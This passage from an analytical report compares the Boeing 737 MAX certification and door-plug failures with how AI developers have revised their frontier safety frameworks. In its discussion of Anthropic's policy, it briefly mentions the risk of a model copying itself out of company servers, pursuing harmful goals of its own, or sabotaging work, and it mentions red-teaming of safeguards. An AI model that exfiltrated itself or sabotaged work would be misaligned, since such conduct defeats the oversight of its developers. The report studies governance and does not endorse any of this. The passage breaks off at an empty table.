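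It is harder to say whether less delegation would have prevented the crashes. The House committee, drawing on the JATR's work, argues that FAA specialists who knew the details of MCAS would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls. But the FAA's certification engineers did not know about the redesign, and Boeing had not sent them the documents. Even if they had delegated none of the certification plans, they could still have assessed the weaker version of MCAS that preceded the redesign.

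Boeing's designees noticed that the system relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly, which supports the argument that people inside a company understand its product best. But their knowledge was of little use because it stayed inside Boeing. Delegating less work would have helped most if FAA engineers had used the extra involvement to ask about test results and late changes. When the FAA certified the corrected MAX in November 2020, it made the findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them, according to HSToday.

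### The established process was followed

The Department of Transportation Inspector General's second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had "followed the established certification process", but that limitations in that process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old aircraft, and the agency did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

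To a large extent, then, this was means-ends decoupling. The FAA and Boeing carried out the prescribed steps, and the steps failed to reveal whether the aircraft was safe. Several features of the process contributed to this:

- The rules directed attention to each change in turn, so nobody had to assess how MCAS, the sensors, the alarms and the pilots would work together.
- The FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures was out of date, according to the JATR.
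- A designee could keep a worrying test result inside Boeing without breaking a specific reporting rule.
- The FAA could hand over work on a critical system after first deciding to keep it.

The JATR concluded that compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety", especially as aircraft systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways. According to Good Morning America, FAA head Steve Dickson told the House committee that "The system is not broken", though he agreed it could improve. The committee saw the crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules as clear evidence that the system was broken. If the Inspector General is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have been enough, because the rules allowed much of what went wrong.

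There was also policy-practice decoupling. Boeing delivered aircraft without a working warning that the approved design required. A Boeing designee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed to a description of MCAS that would attract less scrutiny. The House committee argues that MCAS also broke Boeing's own design requirements, including one that it should "not interfere with dive recovery". Boeing's engineers may have understood this to apply only to normal operation, but in both crashes a malfunctioning MCAS kept the pilots from pulling out of a dive.

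The two failures made each other worse. The FAA relied on Boeing to say which features were new or changed, so withholding information could defeat the process without visibly breaking any rule. Stricter rules would have given little protection if Boeing had still withheld information, and even if Boeing had been more open, the existing rules did not require anyone to examine the whole system. The Inspector General's finding, published in February 2021, does not settle whether anyone acted dishonestly, but American prosecutors had charged Boeing the month before with conspiring to defraud the FAA.

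The records also fit more than one theory of why decoupling happens. The 2013 minutes show something close to the calculation Krawiec describes, since Boeing's staff weighed the cost of an accurate description and chose a cheaper one. Teal's approval of the redesign looks more like the good faith that Meyer and Rowan describe, in which managers assume that specialists are doing their jobs. At the FAA, some staff knew of a change that the responsible engineers did not, and there is no sign that anyone planned this. A single accident can therefore involve both deliberate concealment and ordinary failures to pass on information.

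### What one accident case can establish

Investigators examined MCAS because two aircraft had crashed. Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time, when they were a few emails among hundreds of thousands of pages. Engineers who worked on aircraft that have never crashed probably also raised concerns, and their colleagues may have been right to reassure them. Without records of those exchanges for comparison, nobody can say how much the Boeing emails should have alarmed their readers.

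Most delegated approvals have not ended in disaster. Four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to FAA data that the House committee cites. American airlines flew at least ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had only one passenger death. Delegation therefore probably does not regularly produce aircraft as dangerous as the first MAX. But training, maintenance and air traffic control also keep passengers safe, so the safety record does not show that delegated checks are good.

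National statistics can also hide the failures of an exported product. The Special Committee defended American certification partly by citing a fall in the airline death rate from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in the 2019 fiscal year. Both MAX crashes happened in that fiscal year but barely affected the figure because neither airline was American. Adding the 346 deaths would have raised the rate to around 35, based on about a billion passengers a year.

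Evidence from before the crashes is less subject to hindsight bias. In 2015 the Inspector General found that the FAA's oversight of designees often caught minor problems such as paperwork errors rather than ones that could cause the loss of a critical system. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing its staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe designs. The unions had an interest in protecting FAA jobs, but their prediction was fairly accurate.

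The Boeing 787 had a similar problem. The FAA grounded it in 2013 after batteries caught fire. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed this. Two aircraft from one company are too few to estimate how often delegated certification fails, and the House committee did not investigate any other manufacturer's designees. A better estimate would require independent engineers to recheck a random sample of delegated approvals, including those for aircraft with good safety records, much like the backchecks in Gujarat.

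## Boeing after the crashes, and how far the comparison with AI holds

After the crashes, Boeing rewrote its safety procedures under scrutiny from Congress, prosecutors and the FAA. The gap between its documents and its practice was still wide in early 2024, and most signs of improvement date from 2025 and 2026. This suggests that scrutiny alone is not enough to make a firm follow its own documents within a few years.

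### New rules for designees

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act bans undue pressure on designees and forbids companies to give them tasks unrelated to certification. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also repealed two parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. The act left delegation in place but required aircraft makers to have a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and reducing risks.

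The act also created an expert panel to review whether Boeing's safety measures worked. The panel's 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, lists many changes at the company. In 2019 Boeing opened Speak Up, an online portal where staff could report concerns confidentially. In 2021 it separated the management of designees from the engineers who design aircraft, and in 2022 it gave designees an ombudsperson.

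The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference. But designees' company supervisors could still affect their pay and careers, and also took part in the yearly audit of the designees' work for the FAA. Some designees had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure.

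### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet over Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to CBS News. The four bolts that should have held the plug were missing. Michigan Public (2025) reported that any one of them could have prevented the accident, and that investigators never found out who had refitted the plug without them.

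Boeing's procedures required workers to record whenever they removed a part. The workers who opened this plug at the factory did not record it, and nobody did a quality inspection after they closed it. None of the technicians who specialised in the job were at work at the time, according to Manufacturing Dive.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed Boeing for not giving factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. In *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), it called the problems with removing parts "repetitive and systemic" and criticised the FAA for not making Boeing fix them. This was policy-practice decoupling, since the rule existed and workers repeatedly failed to follow it. There is no sign that anyone planned it, unlike the 2013 decision about how to describe MCAS.

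Boeing's safety management system should have caught a recurring problem like this. In 2009, when the FAA was considering requiring such systems, Boeing said it expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance, and asked that any rule be "non-prescriptive and flexible". Boeing promised in a 2015 settlement to introduce a system, and the FAA accepted the one for its airliner business in 2020. Yet the NTSB concluded that in the two years before the accident the system was inadequate, did not actively look for risks and had no formal FAA oversight, according to Airways' *NTSB*. The FAA had accepted the system before Boeing made it work, as Edelman's theory would predict.

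### Good manuals that staff did not know

The expert panel began work in March 2023 and had nearly finished when the plug blew out. It examined more than 100 policies and procedures, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and interviewed more than 250 people from Boeing and the FAA for at least an hour each.

Boeing's documents described a safety management system that matched the international and FAA frameworks, but many employees did not know about the system or understand its purpose and procedures. The panel thought Boeing had written the documents mainly to satisfy the requirements, so they did little to help ordinary workers understand what to do. The documents also kept changing. When Boeing revised its main manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

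Boeing staff were unsure which reporting system to use, and they doubted that Speak Up was anonymous. Most preferred to take concerns to their manager, but the panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved them. Some employees also hesitated to raise problems because a manager might have to investigate a report from their own part of the company.

Boeing had little evidence of whether its reforms worked. It counted how many employees had finished their safety training but did not measure what they had learned. When the panel asked for data on the measures meant to help designees make sound decisions, Boeing supplied none. Product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

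The panel's findings have limits. The panel relied mainly on qualitative methods and often wrote of "many" employees without giving a percentage. It reviewed no other manufacturer, so staff at other manufacturers might know just as little. One member managed the FAA office that oversees Boeing, so he or she had a stake in how the report judged that oversight. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, but if this affected the answers, it probably made the company look better.

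The panel's method may be as useful for AI as its findings. Someone who read only Boeing's manuals could have concluded that its safety system was sound. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise ask the engineers who run the tests what the framework requires of them, and compare their answers with the text.

### The promise to the Justice Department

Boeing had made another promise in January 2021, to run a compliance programme that would "prevent and detect" fraud throughout its operations. In return, prosecutors agreed that after three years they would drop the charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Boeing also agreed to pay about $2.5 billion in a criminal penalty and compensation to airlines and victims' families. That was at least six times what it might have owed Southwest if MAX pilots had needed simulator training, so being open about MCAS would have been much cheaper.

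The door plug blew out two days before the agreement's three-year term ended. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. The department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the reasons. Workers are supposed to assemble an aircraft in a set order. Correcting a step later may require them to remove and refit parts, which makes mistakes more likely. In risk assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing itself warned that this could lead it to deliver aircraft that were not airworthy. But it did not do enough to reduce the risk, and senior executives prioritized keeping aircraft moving through the factory. The compliance office, which Boeing had set up in 2020, took no part in the assessments.

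In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, Boeing had done this part of the planning, and the problem was getting it to act on the result. An AI developer would do the same if it accurately reported a danger in a system card and then released the model without adequate safeguards.

This is the prosecutors' account, and they also acknowledged that Boeing had taken "considerable steps" to improve its programme. The agreement covered compliance with fraud law, so the breach is only indirect evidence about the safety of the aircraft.

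The case ended without a trial. Boeing and the prosecutors negotiated a guilty plea in July 2024, but the court rejected it that December. Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing had to pay another $243.6 million penalty, pay the families $444.5 million, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Money it had spent since July 2024 counted towards the $455 million. The agreement also required a compliance consultant instead of the independent monitor in the plea deal.

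Judge Reed O'Connor criticised this change, writing that Boeing would fix a dangerous culture through "a consultant of its own choosing", as quoted by a lawyer for the families in Reason (2025). Before the experiment, plants in Gujarat also chose their own auditors. FlightGlobal reported that O'Connor nonetheless dismissed the case in November 2025, because he had no authority to overrule the prosecutors merely for disagreeing with them. The families' appeals failed, and the appeal court's decision took effect in June 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

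### The FAA hands back some of the checking

Every new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the manufacturer built it to the approved design and that it is safe to fly. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing kept its wider authority to certify on the FAA's behalf, which the FAA renewed for three years in 2025. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the two models in alternating weeks, according to the FAA (2025).

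In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all of the certificates itself again. The FAA (2026) said that production quality over eight months had been comparable whether it or Boeing issued them. That is encouraging, and few regulators make such a comparison before they return a power. But Boeing knew which weeks it was issuing the certificates and that the result would affect its authority, and the FAA published no figures with its announcement.

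Both checks could also miss the same defects. The FAA was issuing the certificates for all new MAX aircraft when Boeing built the one that lost its door plug, so FAA inspectors had cleared that aircraft. A final check depends on accurate build records, and there was no record of the plug's removal. The FAA now says that letting Boeing issue certificates again will give FAA inspectors more time for earlier stages of production, where they might have seen workers open the plug.

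The FAA also put pressure on Boeing by limiting production. After the accident it limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the agency gradually raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026. In September 2025 it proposed only $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations around the time of the accident, according to Value The Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. A production limit can cost a large manufacturer far more than that, although this one made little difference in 2024, when investigations and a strike held production well below 38 a month.

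### Aviation and AI compared

Boeing's managers worked under much tighter outside control than AI developers do.

| Question | Airliner | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The FAA, which can add special conditions for unusual features | Each developer, in its own safety framework |
| Who approves the product before release? | The FAA, or designees acting for it, approve the design, the production system and each finished aircraft | The developer |
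| Whom do the people checking it answer to? | Boeing pays designees, but by law they must act for the FAA and independently of Boeing | The developer, for its own staff; outside evaluators usually need its permission for access |
| Does anyone measure failures? | Airlines must report serious faults to a central FAA database, and the NTSB investigates accidents | There is no agreed measure of dangerous abilities, and misuse can stay hidden |
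| How fast does the product change? | Certification takes years, and the approval then usually lasts indefinitely | Developers release several models a year and can change them after release |

The first row matters most because an AI developer can revise its own framework, whereas Boeing could describe MCAS in a misleading way but could not rewrite the FAA's design standards when they became inconvenient. Makers of light sport aircraft, which have one or two seats, do follow standards written by industry, but those are agreed across the industry. Frontier AI developers have more freedom, because each can write its own plan for products that could harm far more people.

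Designees also have a role with no real equivalent at an AI developer. They had a legal duty to represent the FAA, although several failed to tell the agency what they knew about MCAS. A tester at an AI company who doubts a reassuring result represents only the company. Whistleblower rules may protect testers who complain to the government, but they do not give them authority to withhold approval.

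The analogy is weaker in other respects. MCAS activated because a sensor gave false readings, whereas an AI model's safeguards may fail because someone spends weeks looking for a way around them. A test that was adequate at release can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same. An aircraft crash is obvious and leads to an investigation, but a model could help an attacker without anyone finding out.

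AI has the advantage that a developer running a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it for every user within hours, whereas the first grounded MAX aircraft were not cleared to fly again for 20 months. The developer can't do this for copies of the model that people have downloaded.

Boeing's experience shows that detailed standards, government inspectors and legal duties for designees may not be enough to keep practice in line with the documents. It can't show how often AI developers break their promises. But AI developers work without most of these controls, so a well-written framework is weak evidence of what happens inside the company.

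### Who can question the experts

Defenders of delegation argue that regulators cannot avoid it when most of the experts work for the firm. The FAA has estimated that it would need 10,000 more employees to stop delegating, and Congress kept the system even after the crashes killed 346 people. Both facts support the defenders' argument, which may be even stronger for AI because governments would struggle to match developers' salaries.

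A regulator can accept this and still handle the hardest questions itself. The FAA (2026) says it did or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and crew warnings for the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft. It approved the MAX-7 in August 2026 after requiring changes to the flight-control software and a redesign of the engine anti-ice system. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA approved the larger MAX 10 in October, and that the approval also triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet.

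The review of the MAX-7 took almost a decade. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a review ended, so an AI regulator would need people who already understood the developer's methods and could follow its tests as they happened.

Such people are hard to find and keep. The expert panel doubted that the FAA could effectively oversee Boeing's safety management system, and heard that experienced staff were leaving the agency without being replaced. It also heard that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing over the agency's own specialists, as happened with the MAX's rudder cables. The panel recommended requiring managers to consult those specialists before deciding a dispute over the rules.

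## How developers have changed their frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all rewritten their own frameworks. Anthropic had published nine versions by July 2026. Some revisions loosened promises, some added new ones, and several did both.

### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. They worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, and based their standard on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divided it into 65 criteria and scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, in a form such as a number of deaths or a description of a scenario. A company that wrote "we may" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

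Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing the companies with one another is fairer. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 51 percent.

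| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practice | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who can object | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Judging how large a risk is and how much to accept | 17% | 28% | 11 |

The gap is widest in governance, where developers could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks have long had. For judging the size of a risk, even the best practice scores only 28 percent, so developers would first have to invent better methods.

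A frontier developer might struggle to reach 51 percent. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading. A company whose models are far from dangerous can make ambitious promises more easily, because it may never have to act on them. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

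The scores measure what a framework contains, so a company could score well by defining a clear threshold and setting it too high to catch anything. Some companies rank differently on indexes that also measure conduct. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, put Google DeepMind ahead. That index has 33 indicators and covers much more than frameworks.

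### Softer wording at Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, which let them compare the old and new wording.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: revising a safety case after release | It "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
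| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Speeds it up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024 | Speeds it up substantially "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who oversees the framework | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to have it | xAI "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
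| xAI: contacting law enforcement | A commitment to do so "immediately" | "we may notify" |

A company cannot break a promise that it "may" do something, so these changes make gaps between policy and practice harder to find, whether or not the company's conduct has changed. Google DeepMind's new version also allows the company to justify a release by arguing that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models.

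Google DeepMind's revision also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and its framework was the only one of the twelve to cover all four of the main dangers that Stelling and colleagues looked for. xAI's earlier text was a draft, so the company backed away from a proposal rather than a policy in force. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted the draft's specific capability thresholds. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

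Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public document while making its internal procedures stricter. But without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic keeps a much better record. Its first policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which linked more dangerous abilities to stricter safeguards. Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company also promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. This promise matters because a company that sets a limit early cannot fit it to a finished model it wants to sell.

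Before issuing version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some tests without updating the policy. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had created more than minimal risk.

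The new version relaxed some of these rules. Anthropic could now wait six months between rounds of tests instead of three, and it no longer had to show a fixed safety margin. This is a clear case of a developer changing the text to fit its practice. But Anthropic disclosed the shortfalls itself, and it plausibly explained that it needed the longer interval because frequent deadlines had left staff too little time to improve the tests. The new version also required reports on each model's abilities and safeguards, and added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. A forum post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, identified a less visible change. The old policy covered "containment", which included the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company's computers, while the new one covered only security.

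Version 2.0 also made it easier for Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to competitors. According to GovAI, the first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 allowed it if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

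In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), thresholds for different dangers do not fall into neat levels, so the promise would add needless complexity. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. This duty is looser because a company can reconsider a threshold without writing a test for it. However, the update also described more abilities that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, which kept some of the benefit of planning ahead.

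Version 2.2 followed on May 14, 2025, and changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, including those acting for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

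### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the old promises into two groups. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its ASL-3 safeguards. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Protection against theft by the most capable governments is now mostly a recommendation. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the change affects how it will handle more dangerous future models.

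Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the work of large research teams. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether either applies. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do more or it has a clear lead.

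In exchange, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, which the company does not treat as binding. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it went ahead with them. They also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

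Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was getting close to, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released the previous model, so it had already done some of the work that the threshold would have required.

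### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic found that its thresholds did not work as intended. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to do so.

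Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the next thresholds seemed to require protection against government-backed thieves, and he saw no way to achieve it in time without pausing development, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be good enough. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

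Karnofsky has a reason to defend a change he led. But a company rarely benefits from admitting that its risk assessments were under this kind of pressure, so the admission is fairly credible. It also fits evidence from German banks, which gave lower risk estimates when the estimates affected how much capital they had to hold.

Bank regulators responded by limiting banks' freedom over their estimates while keeping the capital requirement. Anthropic did nearly the opposite, removing much of the consequence of an estimate and leaving the estimate to its own staff. This should give the company less reason to avoid an honest estimate, but it also means that less happens when an estimate shows high risk. Anthropic could instead have reduced the pressure on its staff by letting an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

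GovAI considers three choices that Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and later use the exception for competitors' conduct, or drop the promise openly. The second would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added. GovAI prefers the third and thinks the new reports make up for part of the loss. But it also thinks Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors. For instance, Anthropic could have required its board to approve any release above a certain level of ability, or committed a minimum number of staff to its safety goals.

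Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was better than breaking the promise on the day of a release, but he objects that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that he and others deserved criticism for making the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be. Mowshowitz concludes that the new policy contains only statements of intent, and that Anthropic should stop calling them commitments.

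Mowshowitz and Karnofsky disagree more fundamentally about why the old policy had force. Mowshowitz thinks it was the prospect of public anger if Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky thinks it was mostly that everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly backed a goal, so missing it would be embarrassing, and he expects this to work for the Roadmap too. Both are describing *L* from the earlier calculation, the losses from a broken promise other than fines. A company that says in advance that its goals are not binding probably reduces *L*, but it may still meet more of its goals if they are realistic.

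There is a little evidence for Karnofsky's view. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of its goals in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build a method of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic had been only moderately confident that it would succeed, so the goal was not trivial. However, Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

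At the end of November 2026, nine months after giving up the commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejects a pause in development, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, and it is too early to know whether this pause will qualify. It shows that a company may hold back a model without having promised to, but Anthropic can end such a pause whenever it chooses without breaking its policy.

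### Later changes to version 3

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the concern that Anthropic would evaluate itself, because the company's managers can no longer choose the reviewer alone.

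Anthropic also promises to let reviewers publish their concerns about the company if they don't reveal confidential information. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, including Anthropic's version 2.2, none contained a commitment not to interfere with outside findings.

Other changes are harder to classify as stricter or looser. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make new biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a model meets the threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to make weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold includes less destructive weapons but seems to require a more capable model.

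Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research twice within five months of the rewrite. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect when AI makes its own improvement accelerate, and that a steady pace is not a sign of this. The distinction makes sense, but AI could do most of the work needed to sustain progress without crossing this part of the threshold. A separate part applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

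Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people guaranteed to see a complete Risk Report. All staff with regular security clearance could previously read it, but Anthropic now has to show it to only 200 employees or more, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. The company says that as it grows, some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely. The change matters because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

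Readers can follow these changes because Anthropic publishes the old versions of its policy and gives reasons for most changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. But readers still have to compare the texts. GovAI noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentions nuclear and radiological weapons or cyberattacks, and the policy does not explain why.

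### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. The new version allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

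These conditions are stricter than a general right to match competitors. But several developers now have such clauses, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall together. If one company lowers its safeguards, a second may do the same while staying slightly ahead, and the second company's new level then becomes the comparison for a third. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued against fixed thresholds, saying they could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

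OpenAI's list of changes to the new version did not mention that the company had dropped a plan to test fine-tuned versions of its models, except where it would let people download the model itself. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed the omission. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen material, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the change, such as the cost of the tests or a low chance that outsiders could fine-tune the model in dangerous ways, but because it did not list the change, readers had no explanation to assess.

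Under its first framework, OpenAI also had a team looking for new kinds of danger, as Stelling and colleagues point out, and it acknowledged that its list was probably incomplete. The researchers found no commitment to such a process in the 2025 version. This is a serious omission because AI's dangers are still emerging, although OpenAI may continue the work without promising it.

By contrast, the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026, after the warning about Astra, is meant to extend safeguards further into training.

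### A second document for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written another framework to meet legal requirements. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework define catastrophe differently. In the voluntary policy, it means existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic leaves the definitions in particular laws to its compliance documents. Legal definitions can cover much smaller events, as the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which the voluntary policy no longer mentions. The Roadmap and the conditional promises to delay, however, are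 in the voluntary policy.

Anthropic's two documents each cover things the other does not. OpenAI's document for regulators covers more kinds of harm than its other document but is looser about halting work on the most dangerous models, as the earlier comparison showed. So neither company has simply written a thin document for the regulator and kept its real promises elsewhere.

Having two documents makes it harder to see when a company has weakened a promise. A developer can move a danger from one document to the other, and someone who reads only the first will think the company no longer covers it. The split also affects enforcement, because a legal duty to explain changes may apply only to the document written for the regulator, and Anthropic's pause commitment was in the voluntary one. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy because they considered it the more comprehensive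 of the two, so a regulator who examined only the compliance framework could miss much of what the company had promised.

### Telling learning from weakening

Three questions help readers judge a revision. Would the company's next release have violated the old version? Did the company publish a reason for the change that addresses the purpose of the old promise? Did it add something else that serves that purpose? The table applies these questions to three of the changes.

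| Change | Timing | Stated reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
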